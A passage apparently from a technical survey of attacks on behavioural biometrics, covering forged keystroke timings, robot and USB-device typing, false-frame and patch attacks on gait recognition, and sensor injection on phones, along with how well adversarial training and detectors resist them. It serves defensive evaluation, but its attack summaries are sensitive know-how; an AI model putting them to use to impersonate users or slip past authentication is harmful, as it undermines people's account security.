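Training on other people's samples protected well against the first try, but most of that protection was gone by the tenth. The equal error rates did not show how large the difference was on the first try. They were 6.7% to 9.1% for the two-class classifiers and 9.7% to 13.5% for the one-class models, a much smaller gap than in the first column of results.

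These results help explain why Stefan and colleagues' bots did so badly. NoiseBot's forgeries cluster around the average of other people's typing, which Negi and colleagues also try first. A classifier trained on samples from that region rejects them easily, but a one-class model often accepts them.

Much of the attack's later success may come from the number of tries. The simplest one-class model had an equal error rate of 9.7%. If every user were equally exposed, ten random samples from other people would get past the model for 64% of users, compared with 52% for the targeted attack. Some users are easier to impersonate than others, so the real figure for random samples would be lower. Negi and colleagues do not report that figure, but they did compare their attack with an older one, which makes small changes to the average and reached 35% after ten tries.

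A limit on login attempts should therefore help, although an attacker can spread the attempts over several weeks. Raising the threshold is an alternative, but it rejects more genuine users. Even when the same one-class model rejected half of the genuine users' samples, the targeted attack got past it for nearly half the users within ten tries.

### Forgeries built from the victim's typing

An attacker who has recorded the victim's typing can imitate that person directly. Eizaguirre-Peral, Segurola-Gil and Zola (2022), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Network for keystroke presentation attack*, trained a generator on one person's free typing. The generator takes a word and some random numbers and produces timings for each letter. The target was a version of TypeNet, the distance-based network from the first section, trained on 25 people including the victim.

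Eizaguirre-Peral and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.5% when TypeNet compared the victim's real typing with generated typing that kept the original word order, and 95.0% with the words shuffled. They take this to mean that the network attributed the real and generated typing to the same person. However, they used only one victim and 20 generated sequences per test, and did not report how often TypeNet matched the victim's real samples with each other.

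The researchers also stopped training the generator once the discriminator, the network trained to detect its forgeries, could correctly classify more than 85% of both real and generated samples. The forgeries were therefore still easy for such a network to detect, and a defender could probably have blocked many of them by adding them to the training data.

In *Robot Mimicry Attack on Keystroke-Dynamics User Identification and Authentication System*, Yu, Kizilkaya and colleagues (2023) extracted keystroke timings from sound recordings and used a robot arm to imitate them. Ten people typed the password ".tie5Roanl" 150 times each, and a phone recorded some of the sessions. A key makes a loud peak when pressed and a quieter one when released, so the recording gives both hold times and flight times. The arm then typed the password on a real keyboard with a stylus. Because keys register at different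 depths, a learning algorithm adjusted the stylus speed to bring the robot's timings closer to the recorded ones.

The robot raised the equal error rate from 11.1% to 36.6%. A separate classifier, used to identify the typist, was right for 90.3% of the human samples and attributed 89.6% of the robot's samples to the person the robot was imitating. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the room was quiet, the attacker already knew the password, and the robot copied one-finger typing, which avoids the overlapping key presses of fast typing. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker can deliver forged timings without installing malware on the computer.

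Yu and co-authors followed this with *Robot Adversarial Attack on Keystroke Dynamics Based User Authentication System* (2025). According to *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion* (2026), the attack uses generative models to mimic human typing rhythms. By that description, the attack is a synthetic forgery, despite the word "adversarial" in the paper's title.

Attackers can also reuse the victim's recorded input directly. *Adversarial attacks against mouse- and keyboard-based biometric authentication* reports success rates of up to 86% for this approach on typing.

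### How training on forgeries differs from adversarial training

A defender can label forged typing "impostor" and add it to the training data. If G is the generator and *z* its random input, the training minimises

E[L(θ, *x*, *y*)] + E[L(θ, G(*z*), impostor)]

where θ stands for the classifier's weights, L is the loss, and *x* is a real sample with label *y*. As in adversarial training, the classifier learns from correctly labelled attacks. But G does not depend on θ, so the forgeries stay the same however the classifier changes, whereas adversarial training repeats its search after each update.

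Suppose a classifier trains on GaussianBot's forgeries and learns to reject typing without negative flight times. Its loss on those forgeries is then low, so further training on them changes it little. An attacker who adds a few negative flight times may get through. Under adversarial training, a search that could move key events freely would probably find the same weakness in the next batch, and the classifier would have to learn another way to detect forgeries.

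Fixed forgeries have some advantages. They can come from anywhere in the space of possible typing, not only near the impostors' real samples. They also work with classifiers that have no useful gradient, such as decision trees, and the defender has to generate them only once.

A GAN recomputes its forgeries during training, but against its own discriminator. If the defender saves the generator's output and trains a separate classifier on it, the forgeries stay fixed throughout that training.

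### A 2026 test with twelve generators

*QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (Lotto, Marchiori and Conti, 2026) tested how well training on one kind of forgery protects against others. It concerns USB devices such as the Rubber Ducky, which computers accept as keyboards and which type commands by themselves. Criminals have mailed such devices to company employees.

The detector tries to tell human typing from machine typing. It does not verify identity, so it would accept a human impostor who typed by hand. An attacker who uses a machine also has an easier task than in verification, because the timings only have to look human, not match a particular person's.

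Lotto and colleagues started from 18,816 recorded typing sessions, of which they used 15,053 for training and 3,763 for testing. For each session, they made synthetic copies with the same keys but new hold and flight times. The detectors received only the timings, so they could not use the text as a clue. The twelve generators fall into three families:

| Family | Generators | Source of the timings |
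|---|---|---|
| Naive | Three random-number generators | Independent random values within the human range |
| Naive | Empirical pairs | Real pairs of hold and flight times in random order |
| Naive | Conditional bins | Real pairs that followed similar timings in human typing |
| Statistical | Average, uniform, Gaussian | Formulas fitted to the same person's typing, taking account of the preceding keys |
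| Statistical | Histogram, non-stationary histogram | The person's recorded timings after similar keys, with a changing offset in the non-stationary version |
| "Adaptive" | Two GANs | Patterns learned from human sessions |

The paper scores detectors by ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of machine sessions a detector flags against the share of human sessions it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random machine session gets a more machine-like score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three machine sessions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two human sessions score 0.5 and 0.2, the machine session scores higher in five of the six machine-human pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.83.

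### What carried over from one generator to another

Detectors did well when Lotto and colleagues trained and tested them on the same generator. With 70 keystrokes per decision, random forests, each combining the votes of 300 decision trees, scored above 0.9 on all twelve generators. The researchers then tested each of these detectors on the generators it had not been trained on.

Detectors trained on one random-number generator worked almost perfectly on the other two, as expected, since all three draw from the same range and differ only in the algorithm that supplies the numbers. Training on empirical pairs also protected against conditional bins, and vice versa, but neither helped much against the random-number generators.

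Training on forgeries from the two histogram generators gave the broadest protection. The resulting detectors recognised the random-number forgeries and scored above 0.9 on the GANs, but they did poorly on empirical pairs and conditional bins. Training on forgeries from the GANs, the most sophisticated generators, did not reliably protect against much cruder ones. Lotto and colleagues suggest that the GANs cover only a narrow part of the range of human-like timings.

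The two generators that the histogram-trained detectors missed both build their forgeries entirely from real people's pairs of hold and flight times. A detector therefore has to identify consecutive pairs that do not belong together. For example, a slow typist's pause might come straight after a fast typist's burst.

Data preparation may have made the other forgeries easier to spot. Lotto and colleagues changed negative timings to zero in the statistical forgeries, and the GANs' method of scaling timings cannot produce negative values. They do not say whether they treated the human sessions the same way. If the human sessions kept their negative flight times, a detector could recognise many forgeries by the lack of overlapping keystrokes. Forgeries made of real pairs could still contain these overlaps, which would fit the results.

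### Mixing the forgeries

Lotto and colleagues next trained random forests on mixtures of forgeries from different generators. They kept the total number of forgeries fixed, so including more from one generator meant including fewer from the others.

| Forgeries in training | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| 50% conditional bins, 50% random-number | Stable within the naive family |
| 33% non-stationary histogram, 34% uniform, 33% Gaussian | Stable within the statistical family |
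| 50% non-stationary histogram, 50% conditional bins | Weak on the average and uniform generators |
| 70% non-stationary histogram, 30% conditional bins | Somewhat better on the statistical family, still weak on average and uniform |
| 70% non-stationary histogram, 25% conditional bins, 5% average | Much better on average and uniform |
| 70% non-stationary histogram, 20% conditional bins, 7% GAN, 3% average | Better on GANs, slightly worse on conditional generators |

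With the four-part mixture in the last row, the detector scored above 0.9 on nine of the twelve generators at 70 keystrokes. It scored 0.887 on the average generator, 0.714 on empirical pairs and 0.712 on conditional bins.

The score for conditional bins is striking because the detector had trained on them. They made up 20% of the forgeries, or about 3,000 sessions. A random forest trained only on conditional bins had five times as many of these sessions and scored above 0.9. Lotto and colleagues attribute such losses to dilution, meaning that when a fixed number of forgeries is split among several kinds, the detector has too few examples of each kind to learn it well.

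A defender could avoid the fixed total by training on all twelve copies of each session and giving the human sessions more weight to compensate. Lotto and colleagues do not report testing this. This approach might help with dilution, but forgeries made of real human timings would still overlap with human typing.

A detector with a high ROC-AUC can also still make many errors. If human and machine scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a ROC-AUC of 0.9 corresponds to an equal error rate of 18%, and 0.712 to one of 35%. The assumption is a simplification, but it gives error rates close to those Yu and colleagues reported, which were 11.1% at a ROC-AUC of 0.956 and 36.6% at 0.681.

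An operator would want far fewer false alarms than this. Someone who types 14,000 keystrokes a day fills 200 windows of 70 keystrokes, so wrongly flagging even 1% of human windows would cause two false alarms a day. At that 1% rate, and under the same assumption, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.9 would catch 30% of machine sessions, and one with a ROC-AUC of 0.712 would catch 6%.

Scores rose quickly between 10 and 70 keystrokes and mostly levelled off by 100, so waiting for more brings little improvement. A short malicious command may already have run by the time a detector has collected 70 keystrokes.

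### Why the "adaptive" attacker is not adaptive

Lotto and colleagues call their GAN attacker adaptive because it learns from human typing. But it has no access to the detector, and they trained both GANs without the detector's scores, so the attacker is not adaptive in the sense used for other defences.

A truly adaptive attack can be simple. PGD does not work directly on a random forest because the forest's score changes in jumps, but an attacker with a copy of the detector can generate several sessions and send the one with the most human-like score. If the detector has a ROC-AUC of 0.9 and flags 5% of human sessions, 43% of forgeries would pass, under the same assumption of normal scores. If the attacker generated five forgeries whose scores varied independently, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would pass.

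The study therefore measures how well detectors perform against unfamiliar generators, and provides little evidence about attackers who have studied the detector. Lotto and colleagues also did not send the forgeries through a real USB device, which could make the timings less precise or add patterns that reveal the forgery. They divided the data by session and do not show that different people typed the training and test sessions. The detectors may have been tested on people whose typing they had trained on, although in use they would have to accept typing from new people.

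### Gradient attacks on typing verifiers

Lahrech and colleagues, whose poisoning experiments appear in earlier sections, also ran white-box attacks on undefended verifiers. One of their tasks was typing on a phone, recorded through the touchscreen and motion sensors. The attacks altered input sequences so that they would pass as a particular enrolled user's:

| Network | Ordinary impostor samples accepted | FGSM success | PGD success |
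|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 16% | 40% | 52% |
| Convolutional | 18% | 45% | 58% |

These networks had no defence, yet they rejected 42% to 48% of the PGD samples. White-box attacks on undefended image classifiers usually succeed almost every time, so the perturbation budget was probably small or the attack was weak. The paper doesn't report the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps. It also doesn't describe any rule for keeping the altered sequences physically possible.

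A defended network that rejected 45% of such samples would therefore be no better than an undefended one. Anyone testing a defence on typing would first need an attack that nearly always beats the undefended network.

Data for such a test already exist. In one of the public datasets that Negi and colleagues used, 51 people each typed ".tie5Roanl" 400 times. That is enough to train a separate verifier for each person, set its threshold and keep samples for testing. The test should include repeated tries with other people's typing as well as gradient attacks.

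Defensive distillation is unlikely to help much against the forgeries in this section, because the bots, the K-means++ attacks, the GANs and the 2023 robot do not use the verifier's gradients. Adversarial training is more likely to work against the K-means++ attacks, since moving the decision boundary away from known impostors might also exclude others who type like them. Adversarial training against a good copy of the victim's own rhythm would create the labelling conflict described earlier.

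## How have the defences performed on gait filmed by cameras?

Adversarial training worked well on filmed gait in one study, though only against a weak attack. In *Secure Gait Recognition-Based Smart Surveillance Systems Against Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Bukhari, Yasmin and colleagues retrained a gait network on attacked images, and its error rate under attack fell from more than 70% to about 2%. They recomputed the attack on the retrained network, which Qin and colleagues did not report doing in their mouse experiments. *Boosting Robustness of Silhouette-Based Gait Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also concerns defence, so this may not be the only test of a defence on filmed gait.

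Stronger attacks exist, including one that replaces a single frame in forty. The main attacks were tested on networks that had neither adversarial training nor defensive distillation.

### One false frame in forty

Most attacks on image classifiers add faint noise to every pixel. He, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Temporal Sparse Adversarial Attack on Sequence-based Gait Recognition* that this works poorly against gait recognition. Noise added to the video is lost when software extracts the silhouettes, and noise added to the silhouettes is easy to see because their pixels should be purely black or white.

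Their attack leaves most frames alone and replaces a few with invented silhouettes that look like real walkers. The silhouettes come from a GAN trained on CASIA-B, a standard collection of 124 people filmed from 11 angles. Each person walks ten times: six times normally, twice with a bag and twice in a coat. The GAN's generator G turns a list of 128 numbers, *z*, into a silhouette. The attack then works as follows:

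1. Choose the frames to replace and start each one from a random *z*.
2. Generate the silhouettes, put them into the sequence, and compute the recogniser's features for the altered sequence.
3. Work out how changing *z* would move those features away from the original ones, and adjust *z* accordingly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a hundred times.

In effect, the search maximises

d(f(X), f(X\*)) + λ · log D(G(*z*))

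where X is the original sequence, X\* the altered one, f the recogniser's features and d the distance between them. D is the probability that the GAN's second network, the discriminator, gives to the silhouette being real. The second term therefore keeps the search among plausible human shapes.

The main target was GaitSet, a network that treats the silhouettes as an unordered set, and the attacker had full access to it. He and colleagues also tested the attack on CASIA-A, a separate collection of 20 people that played no part in training the recogniser or the generator:

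| Frames replaced | People correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 67.78% |
| 1 in 40 | 28.33% |
| 1 in 20 | 15.55% |
| 1 in 10 | 5.11% |

Inserting frames works as well as replacing them. Adding one false silhouette to 30 real ones fooled GaitSet 52.49% of the time, and adding three fooled it 96.29% of the time. Impersonating a chosen person is harder. On CASIA-B, with people walking normally, replacing one frame in forty made the sequence pass as the chosen person 15% of the time, and replacing one in ten did so 66% of the time.

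He and colleagues also replaced frames with real silhouettes of other people, and with generated silhouettes that they had not optimised. Both changes lowered GaitSet's accuracy only slightly, so the damage comes from optimising the replacement frame rather than from replacing a frame at all. A single frame can do this much harm if a network keeps only the highest value of each feature across all frames, as set-based networks often do. A false frame then needs higher values than the real frames on only enough features to change the result.

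Using the order of the frames did not help much. SelfGait, a network that learns from the sequence of poses, correctly identified 91.1% of normal walkers. With four false frames among 30 real ones, it identified 18% to 20%, wherever the researchers put the false frames.

*Attacking Gait Recognition Systems via Silhouette Guided GANs* (2019) proposes an earlier attack that needs control of the whole video, intercepting the camera's stream and substituting synthetic footage of another walker. In He and colleagues' comparison, that attack succeeded in 82% of impersonation attempts, while their own succeeded in 78% and altered a fifth of the frames.

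### Do gait energy images resist the attack?

A gait energy image averages all the silhouettes in a sequence, so one false frame in forty can change a pixel by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. He and colleagues altered sequences to attack GaitSet, then tested them on GaitGAN, a recogniser that uses gait energy images. GaitGAN's accuracy fell only from 52.2% to 49.1%, and they concluded that gait energy images are more robust than GaitSet's features.

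However, the test favoured GaitGAN because it used a transfer attack, with frames chosen to disturb GaitSet and no attempt to steer the average. An adaptive attacker would search for silhouettes that push the average in a harmful direction, and could replace more frames. Replacing one frame in ten can change a pixel of the average by up to 0.1. In Bukhari and colleagues' experiments, changes of no more than 0.08 per pixel made an undefended network misidentify most walkers. The false frames must look like people, which limits the patterns of change they can produce, but a much stronger attack than the one He and colleagues tried may still be possible.

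### Why training on pixel noise does not cover it

A false silhouette flips pixels between 0 and 1, a change far larger than the standard image budget of 8/255. Training on noise within that budget never exposes the network to the kind of input the attack produces.

Raising the budget to 1 would include every false frame, but it would also include every other sequence, among them real recordings of other people. No network could give the right answer for all of them. The training attack could instead limit the number of altered frames, as suggested earlier:

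min_θ E[ max L(θ, X\*(Φ, *z*), *y*) ],  with at most K frames in Φ

Φ is the set of replaced frames, and the inner maximum is taken over Φ and *z*. A hundred search steps per batch would need about 14 times as many gradient computations as the seven steps of ordinary PGD training, and each computation would also pass through the generator. Developers could shorten the search, but they would risk training against a weak attack.

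The labelling conflict found in typing verifiers hardly arises with filmed gait. If one frame in a sequence of 40 is false, the other 39 still show the original walker, so the original label remains correct.

He and colleagues compared their method with FGSM and PGD, applied to the same number of frames with a budget of 1. Their attack lowered GaitSet's accuracy further in every setting. But a budget of 1 allowed PGD to reach any silhouette that the generator could make, so PGD's weaker results reflect a poorer search. PGD ran for 20 steps, compared with 100 for their attack. Training against PGD with this budget would therefore permit meaningless inputs and still miss some of the harmful ones.

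### Detecting and repairing false frames

He and colleagues acknowledge that their false silhouettes do not match the poses in neighbouring frames. *GaitReload* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) bases its defence on this weakness. A detector looks for frames that break the continuity of the walk, and the system replaces them by interpolating between their neighbours. It then runs the recogniser again on the repaired sequence and corrects the result. Du and colleagues report large improvements on three gait collections, for both altered video and altered silhouettes.

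GaitReload uses attack samples to train a detector, so it is neither adversarial training of the recogniser nor distillation. An attacker who knew about the detector could penalise abrupt changes of pose in the search, or choose several consecutive frames that fit together. Tramèr and colleagues defeated detectors for image classifiers by accounting for the detectors in the attack in this way, and GaitReload would need the same test.

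*Edge-Oriented Adversarial Attack for Deep Gait Recognition* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes another attack, which should be harder for a pose detector to catch because it leaves the walker's pose unchanged. It alters only pixels along the edge of the silhouette, and only in some frames. Small errors along the outline also occur when software extracts silhouettes from ordinary video. The paper reports high success rates in laboratory and outdoor recordings and calls for research on defences.

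### Retraining on universal perturbations

Bukhari and colleagues studied a different threat, the universal perturbation, which is a single pattern of changes that causes errors on many inputs. An attacker computes it once and adds it to every walker's image.

Their network takes a gait energy image of 240 by 240 pixels. It has four blocks, each with a layer of small filters followed by a layer that shrinks the image. A final layer has one output per person. They used normal walks from CASIA-B, training on four walks by each of the 124 people and testing on two. The network identified the person correctly in 97.61% of unaltered test images, averaged over five runs.

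The attack starts with an empty pattern ρ and goes through the training images up to 15 times. Whenever the network still identifies an image correctly with ρ added, the attack computes an FGSM step for that image, adds the step to ρ, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the budget. Bukhari and colleagues did not aim at any particular wrong identity, so the attack tests avoidance, not impersonation.

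To defend the network, they used this procedure:

1. Compute ten universal perturbations on the trained network.
2. Take a random half of the unaltered training images and add attacked images, each altered by one of the ten perturbations chosen at random.
3. Train the network on this mixture for ten more epochs, with the correct identities as labels.
4. Compute new universal perturbations on the retrained network and test it on those.

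Step 4 settles whether the attack was out of date: it was not. The table gives the share of test images that the network misidentified, with random patterns of the same size for comparison:

| Budget | Universal, before | Random, before | Universal, after | Random, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, 8 | 47% | 8% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Euclidean, 10 | 72% | 8% | 2% | 1.45% |
| Maximum, 0.06 | 30% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
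| Maximum, 0.08 | 74% | 8% | 2% | 2.3% |

These rates count every misidentified image, including those the network gets wrong without an attack. After retraining, accuracy on unaltered images was about 97.98%, or five errors in the 248 test images. That is also an error rate of 2%, so the recomputed perturbations added practically no errors. Unlike the robust image classifiers described earlier, the network did not lose accuracy on unaltered images.

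### A universal attack is weaker than a tailored one

The attacker in this experiment has to use the same pattern for everybody. Let e(*x*) be 1 if the network misidentifies the image *x* and 0 if it does not. Then, for *n* images and the same budget,

max_ρ (1/*n*) · Σ e(x_i + ρ) ≤ (1/*n*) · Σ max_δ e(x_i + δ)

On the left, the attacker must use one pattern ρ for all the images, whereas on the right they can choose a separate δ for each. For example, if brightening a pixel near the knee makes the network misidentify one walker and darkening it makes the network misidentify another, a universal perturbation can fool the network about only one of them, while separate perturbations can fool it about both.

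A white-box attacker could therefore cause an error rate of at least 2%, and possibly far higher. Bukhari and colleagues did not try PGD on individual images. Each step of their attack used FGSM, and networks trained against FGSM sometimes have gradients that misdirect it. A recomputed attack could therefore fail either because the network has become robust or because its gradients have become useless to the attack.

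The results with random patterns are some evidence of a real improvement. Before retraining, these patterns raised the error rate from about 2% to between 6% and 8%, and afterwards they barely raised it. Random patterns use no gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain this change. The change shows that the network became less sensitive to noise in general, but it is only weak evidence of how the network handles the worst pattern within the budget. Testing with perturbations computed on a separately trained copy of the network, or with a larger budget, would be a better check.

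The test conditions were also easy. CASIA-B films each walk from 11 angles, but two test images per person means only one image per walk, so the test covered a single angle or its equivalent. It left out the walks with bags and coats. The same 124 people appeared in training and testing, whereas GaitSet was tested on matching 50 people who were not in its training data. A network with a fixed output for each known person may be easier to defend than one that must match new people.

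Even so, this is a better test of adversarial training than the mouse experiment. Bukhari and colleagues explain how they recomputed the attack and report the budgets, and the undefended network fails badly under the attack. The result supports retraining as a defence against attacks that use one pattern for everyone. An attacker would have to apply such a pattern inside the recognition software, where the gait energy image exists, and someone with that access could usually compute a tailored change too.

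### Patches placed by reinforcement learning

*Evaluating gait system vulnerabilities through PPO and GAN-generated adversarial attacks* (Saoudi, Jaafari and Jai Andaloussi, 2026) describes an attack that confines its changes to a small square patch on the gait energy image. A GAN generates the patch, and a reinforcement learning agent positions it by moving it up, down, left or right. The agent receives a reward of 10 if the network's confidence in the correct person falls or stays the same, and a penalty of 10 if that confidence rises. The agent stops once the network misidentifies the person.

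The target network followed earlier work by Bukhari and colleagues but used six filter layers instead of four, and it had no defence. The most effective attack setting reduced accuracy from 98.10% to 31.40% on CASIA-B, and from 97.74% to 40.39% on OU-ISIR, a collection of 68 people walking on a treadmill in different clothes.

The search was probably incomplete. Results depended heavily on a setting that Saoudi and colleagues call the number of transition steps, apparently how far the patch moves at a time. Accuracy on CASIA-B was 68.75% with one step, 31.40% with five and 60.86% with ten. If the setting does control distance, an agent that moves the patch one pixel at a time can reach every position that the others can, so a complete search would have lowered accuracy at least as much with one step as with five.

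Saoudi and colleagues' network could check every position for a given patch in about seven minutes, since an image of 240 by 240 pixels has at most 57,600 positions and the network processes 32 images in 0.23 seconds. Their agent needs about six minutes for its 50 rounds. Trying every position would give a firmer figure. It would also work against a distilled network, which would give the agent little to learn from because it reports almost complete confidence until the decision flips.

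Saoudi and colleagues present their attack as stronger than earlier ones. Their comparison lists an accuracy of 67.78% under He and colleagues' attack, but that figure is GaitSet's accuracy on CASIA-A with no frames replaced. Under attack, its accuracy fell to between 5.11% and 28.33%, lower than the 31.40% that Saoudi and colleagues achieved. The two studies used different networks and data, so the figures do not show which attack is stronger.

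Bukhari and colleagues' retraining might not stop a patch. Their training images contained changes of at most 0.08 per pixel, spread over the whole image, whereas a patch can change its pixels by the full range from black to white and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Adversarial training against patches would require placing a patch on each training image, searching for the most harmful position and repeating this as the network changed. Saoudi and colleagues attacked only the undefended network, although the two networks are similar enough that testing the patch on a retrained version would have been straightforward.

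### GaitProtector and recognition without consent

There can be legitimate reasons to defeat gait recognition. A hospital, for example, may want to hide patients' identities when it shares recordings of them walking. *GaitProtector* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this purpose, which alters a sequence of silhouettes so that recognisers no longer identify the walker and tend to name a chosen other person instead.

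GaitProtector relies on a video diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic video. It converts the silhouettes into the model's internal representation, partly adds noise, and then adjusts that representation 50 times to lower

1.5 · [1 − cos(e_pro, e_tar)] + 0.1 · cos(e_pro, e_src)

Here e_pro, e_tar and e_src are a recogniser's embeddings of the protected sequence, the target person and the original walker, and cos measures the similarity between two embeddings. The first term makes the result more similar to the target, and the second makes it less similar to the original. The diffusion model keeps the output close to plausible human movement.

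Duan and colleagues tested it as a transfer attack. They had three recognisers, computed the changes on two of them and tested the third, which had also been trained on different data. The test used 120 pairs of sequences, from 15 walkers and two targets. For comparison, they built a simpler attack that applies PGD to the outline of the silhouette and keeps every pixel black or white:

| Recogniser tested | Correct, unaltered | Correct, outline PGD | Correct, GaitProtector | GaitProtector named the target |
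|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGaitV2 | 89.6% | 3.3% | 15.0% | 56.7% |
| SwinGait | 85.9% | 1.7% | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| GaitBase | 86.1% | 10.0% | 31.7% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.2% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 47.5% |

The fall from 89.6% to 15.0% that Duan and colleagues report in their summary is for DeepGaitV2. GaitBase still identified nearly a third of the protected walkers. The simpler attack, outline PGD, hid identities better on all three recognisers, but it produced jagged shapes, and the recognisers named the target less often. It also did more damage to medical use. A scoliosis-screening classifier was right 91.4% of the time on original recordings, 74.2% after GaitProtector and 59.3% after outline PGD.

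In this setting the adaptive opponent is the operator who still wants to recognise people. Duan and colleagues tested only one countermeasure by that operator, rounding every pixel to black or white before recognition. On average, this raised correct identification only from 17.8% to 20.0%, so the protection does not depend on faint shades of grey. They did not test a recogniser that used adversarial training or defensive distillation.

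An operator with a copy of the tool could train the recogniser on protected sequences labelled with the original walkers, which would be adversarial training against avoidance. Altering one 30-frame sequence takes about three minutes on a high-end graphics processor. The usual training portion of CASIA-B has 8,140 sequences, so altering each once would take about 17 days on one processor. Repeating this after every update to the recogniser would be impractical, but a fixed set of altered sequences might be enough to recover some identities. *MIRAGE* (2026), which describes a privacy tool for smart glasses, includes such an opponent, a gait network trained on the protected poses. That network reads skeletons instead of silhouettes, so its results would not carry over directly to GaitProtector.

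The outline attack may be more useful to defenders than GaitProtector itself. It preserves the form of a silhouette, works with ordinary gradient steps and needs no diffusion model. Adversarial training could use it instead of pixel noise, with a limit on how far the outline can move. The limit would have to be fairly tight, because body shape helps identify a walker.

### Training on corrupted video

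Cameras also produce bad images when there is no attack. *RobustGait* (Sayera, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested six gait recognisers on video with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions included blur, sensor noise, fog, rain, frozen frames and objects that hid part of the walker. The researchers applied them to the colour video before extracting the silhouettes, so that extraction errors would reach the recogniser as they do in practice. The paper appeared at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026.

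They also tried two ways of making SwinGait more resistant. Noise-aware training mixes silhouettes from corrupted video into the training data. Their distillation method starts from a teacher network trained on clean silhouettes and a student with the same design. The student sees clean and corrupted silhouettes and learns to produce the embeddings that the teacher gives for the clean ones. Only a small set of added weights changes during this training. The table shows the share of walkers correctly identified on CASIA-B:

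| Training | Clean: normal | Clean: bag | Clean: coat | Corrupted: normal | Corrupted: bag | Corrupted: coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.9% | 82.6% | 62.1% | 66.4% | 55.3% | 38.3% |
| Noise-aware | 85.9% | 73.2% | 46.1% | 76.3% | 63.4% | 42.1% |
| Distillation | 89.6% | 79.9% | 57.0% | 71.3% | 59.1% | 38.3% |

Noise-aware training gave the best results on corrupted video, but accuracy on clean recordings of people in coats fell by 16 points. Most of its benefit came from the first 25% to 30% of corrupted data. Distillation kept most of the clean accuracy and gained about half as much as noise-aware training on corrupted video, with no gain for people in coats. On surveillance footage from the MEVID collection, which the network had not trained on, the original network ranked the right person first 6.3% of the time and the distilled one 9.2%.

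Sayera and colleagues' method has little in common with defensive distillation. The student learns to match embeddings instead of softened class probabilities, and its resistance comes from training on corrupted inputs rather than from the inflated logits that hid gradients in the original defence. The method is closer to adversarial distillation, with random corruption in place of the attack.

*RobustGait* did not test either method against an attacker. Training on corrupted data lowers the average loss over random changes, while adversarial training is meant to lower the loss for the worst change. Suppose one in 10,000 possible false frames makes a recogniser name the wrong person. Random corruption will produce such a frame about 0.01% of the time and hardly affect the measured accuracy, but an attacker who follows the gradient may find one within a hundred steps.

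A gait recogniser can tolerate random faults in its input and still be vulnerable to deliberate attack. In tests by Sayera and colleagues, GaitSet was among the most stable recognisers when frames froze or went missing, because it does not depend on frame order. But an attack by He and colleagues fooled the same design more than half the time by adding one optimised frame to 30. Bukhari and colleagues found a similar gap in an undefended network, which had an error rate of 8% under random patterns and 74% under a universal perturbation of the same size.

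He and colleagues set aside noise in the source video because it did not survive silhouette extraction, and CASIA-B's original silhouettes came from simple background subtraction. But newer systems extract silhouettes with neural networks, and Sayera and colleagues found that blur and noise in the video pass through these networks and damage recognition. An attacker with copies of the extractor and the recogniser could compute gradients through both and look for small changes to the video that distort the silhouettes in a chosen way. Adversarial training on finished silhouettes would not limit what the extractor can be made to produce, so a test of a defended camera system should begin with the video.

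## How have the defences performed on gait measured by motion sensors?

Adversarial training has helped only modestly with gait recorded by sensors other than cameras. In the test closest to the method described earlier, retraining a network that identifies nine people by their walk raised its accuracy under gradient attacks by 5 to 14 percentage points. A brief literature search in December 2026 found no test of defensive distillation on this kind of data, though one may exist. Most researchers have attacked undefended systems or added checks around the classifier.

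A phone's accelerometer and gyroscope measure the walk directly, so an attacker's changes don't have to survive silhouette extraction. Malware may be able to replace the readings. *One Cycle Attack* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that feeds false data to an Android phone's motion sensors through the phone's debugging interface, using an app that has permission only to access the internet.

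### Attacks on undefended phone systems

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Systems for User Identification* (2020) reports attacks on four convolutional networks that identify 50 people from their phones' motion readings. Gradient attacks raised the error rate of the attacked network to about 100%. Some methods produced attacks that worked only on the network used to compute them, but others produced attacks that also worked on different architectures. Keeping the architecture secret would therefore not be a reliable defence. The error rates count any wrong name, so they don't measure how often an attacker could pass as a chosen user.

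*Fooling A Deep-Learning Based Gait Behavioral Biometric System* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) assumes a weaker attacker, who has limited knowledge of the gait network and none of the genuine user. The attacker queries the system, trains a surrogate on its outputs and runs FGSM on the surrogate. Success depended heavily on how well the surrogate imitated the target, and therefore on how many queries the system allowed. Limiting login attempts should weaken this attack, but distillation probably wouldn't, since the attack never uses the target's gradients.

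Huang, Di Troia and Stamp (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models and Adversarial Attacks on Accelerometer-Based Gesture Authentication*, call their network "surprisingly robust", but they tested it with a much weaker attack. They asked 46 people to write a signature in the air 50 times while holding a phone. A convolutional network identified the writer 89% to 94% of the time. The attacker had the users' recordings but not the network, and trained a GAN to generate similar recordings. Huang and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy against these forgeries without giving a figure, and suspect the forgeries were too similar to one another.

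The study also mixed up to 1,840 generated signatures into 1,840 real ones before training, and accuracy stayed between 92.2% and 94.8%. It presents this as resistance to poisoning but doesn't say how the generated signatures were labelled. A good imitation labelled as the person it imitates would be harmless extra training data. None of these attacks used the network's gradient, so the study is not evidence of robustness to adversarial examples.

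### Radar images of a walk

Radar can record gait without a camera or a worn sensor. Moving body parts change the frequency of the reflected signal, and software plots these changes over time as an image called a micro-Doppler spectrogram. Neural networks that classify images can then identify the walker from the spectrogram.

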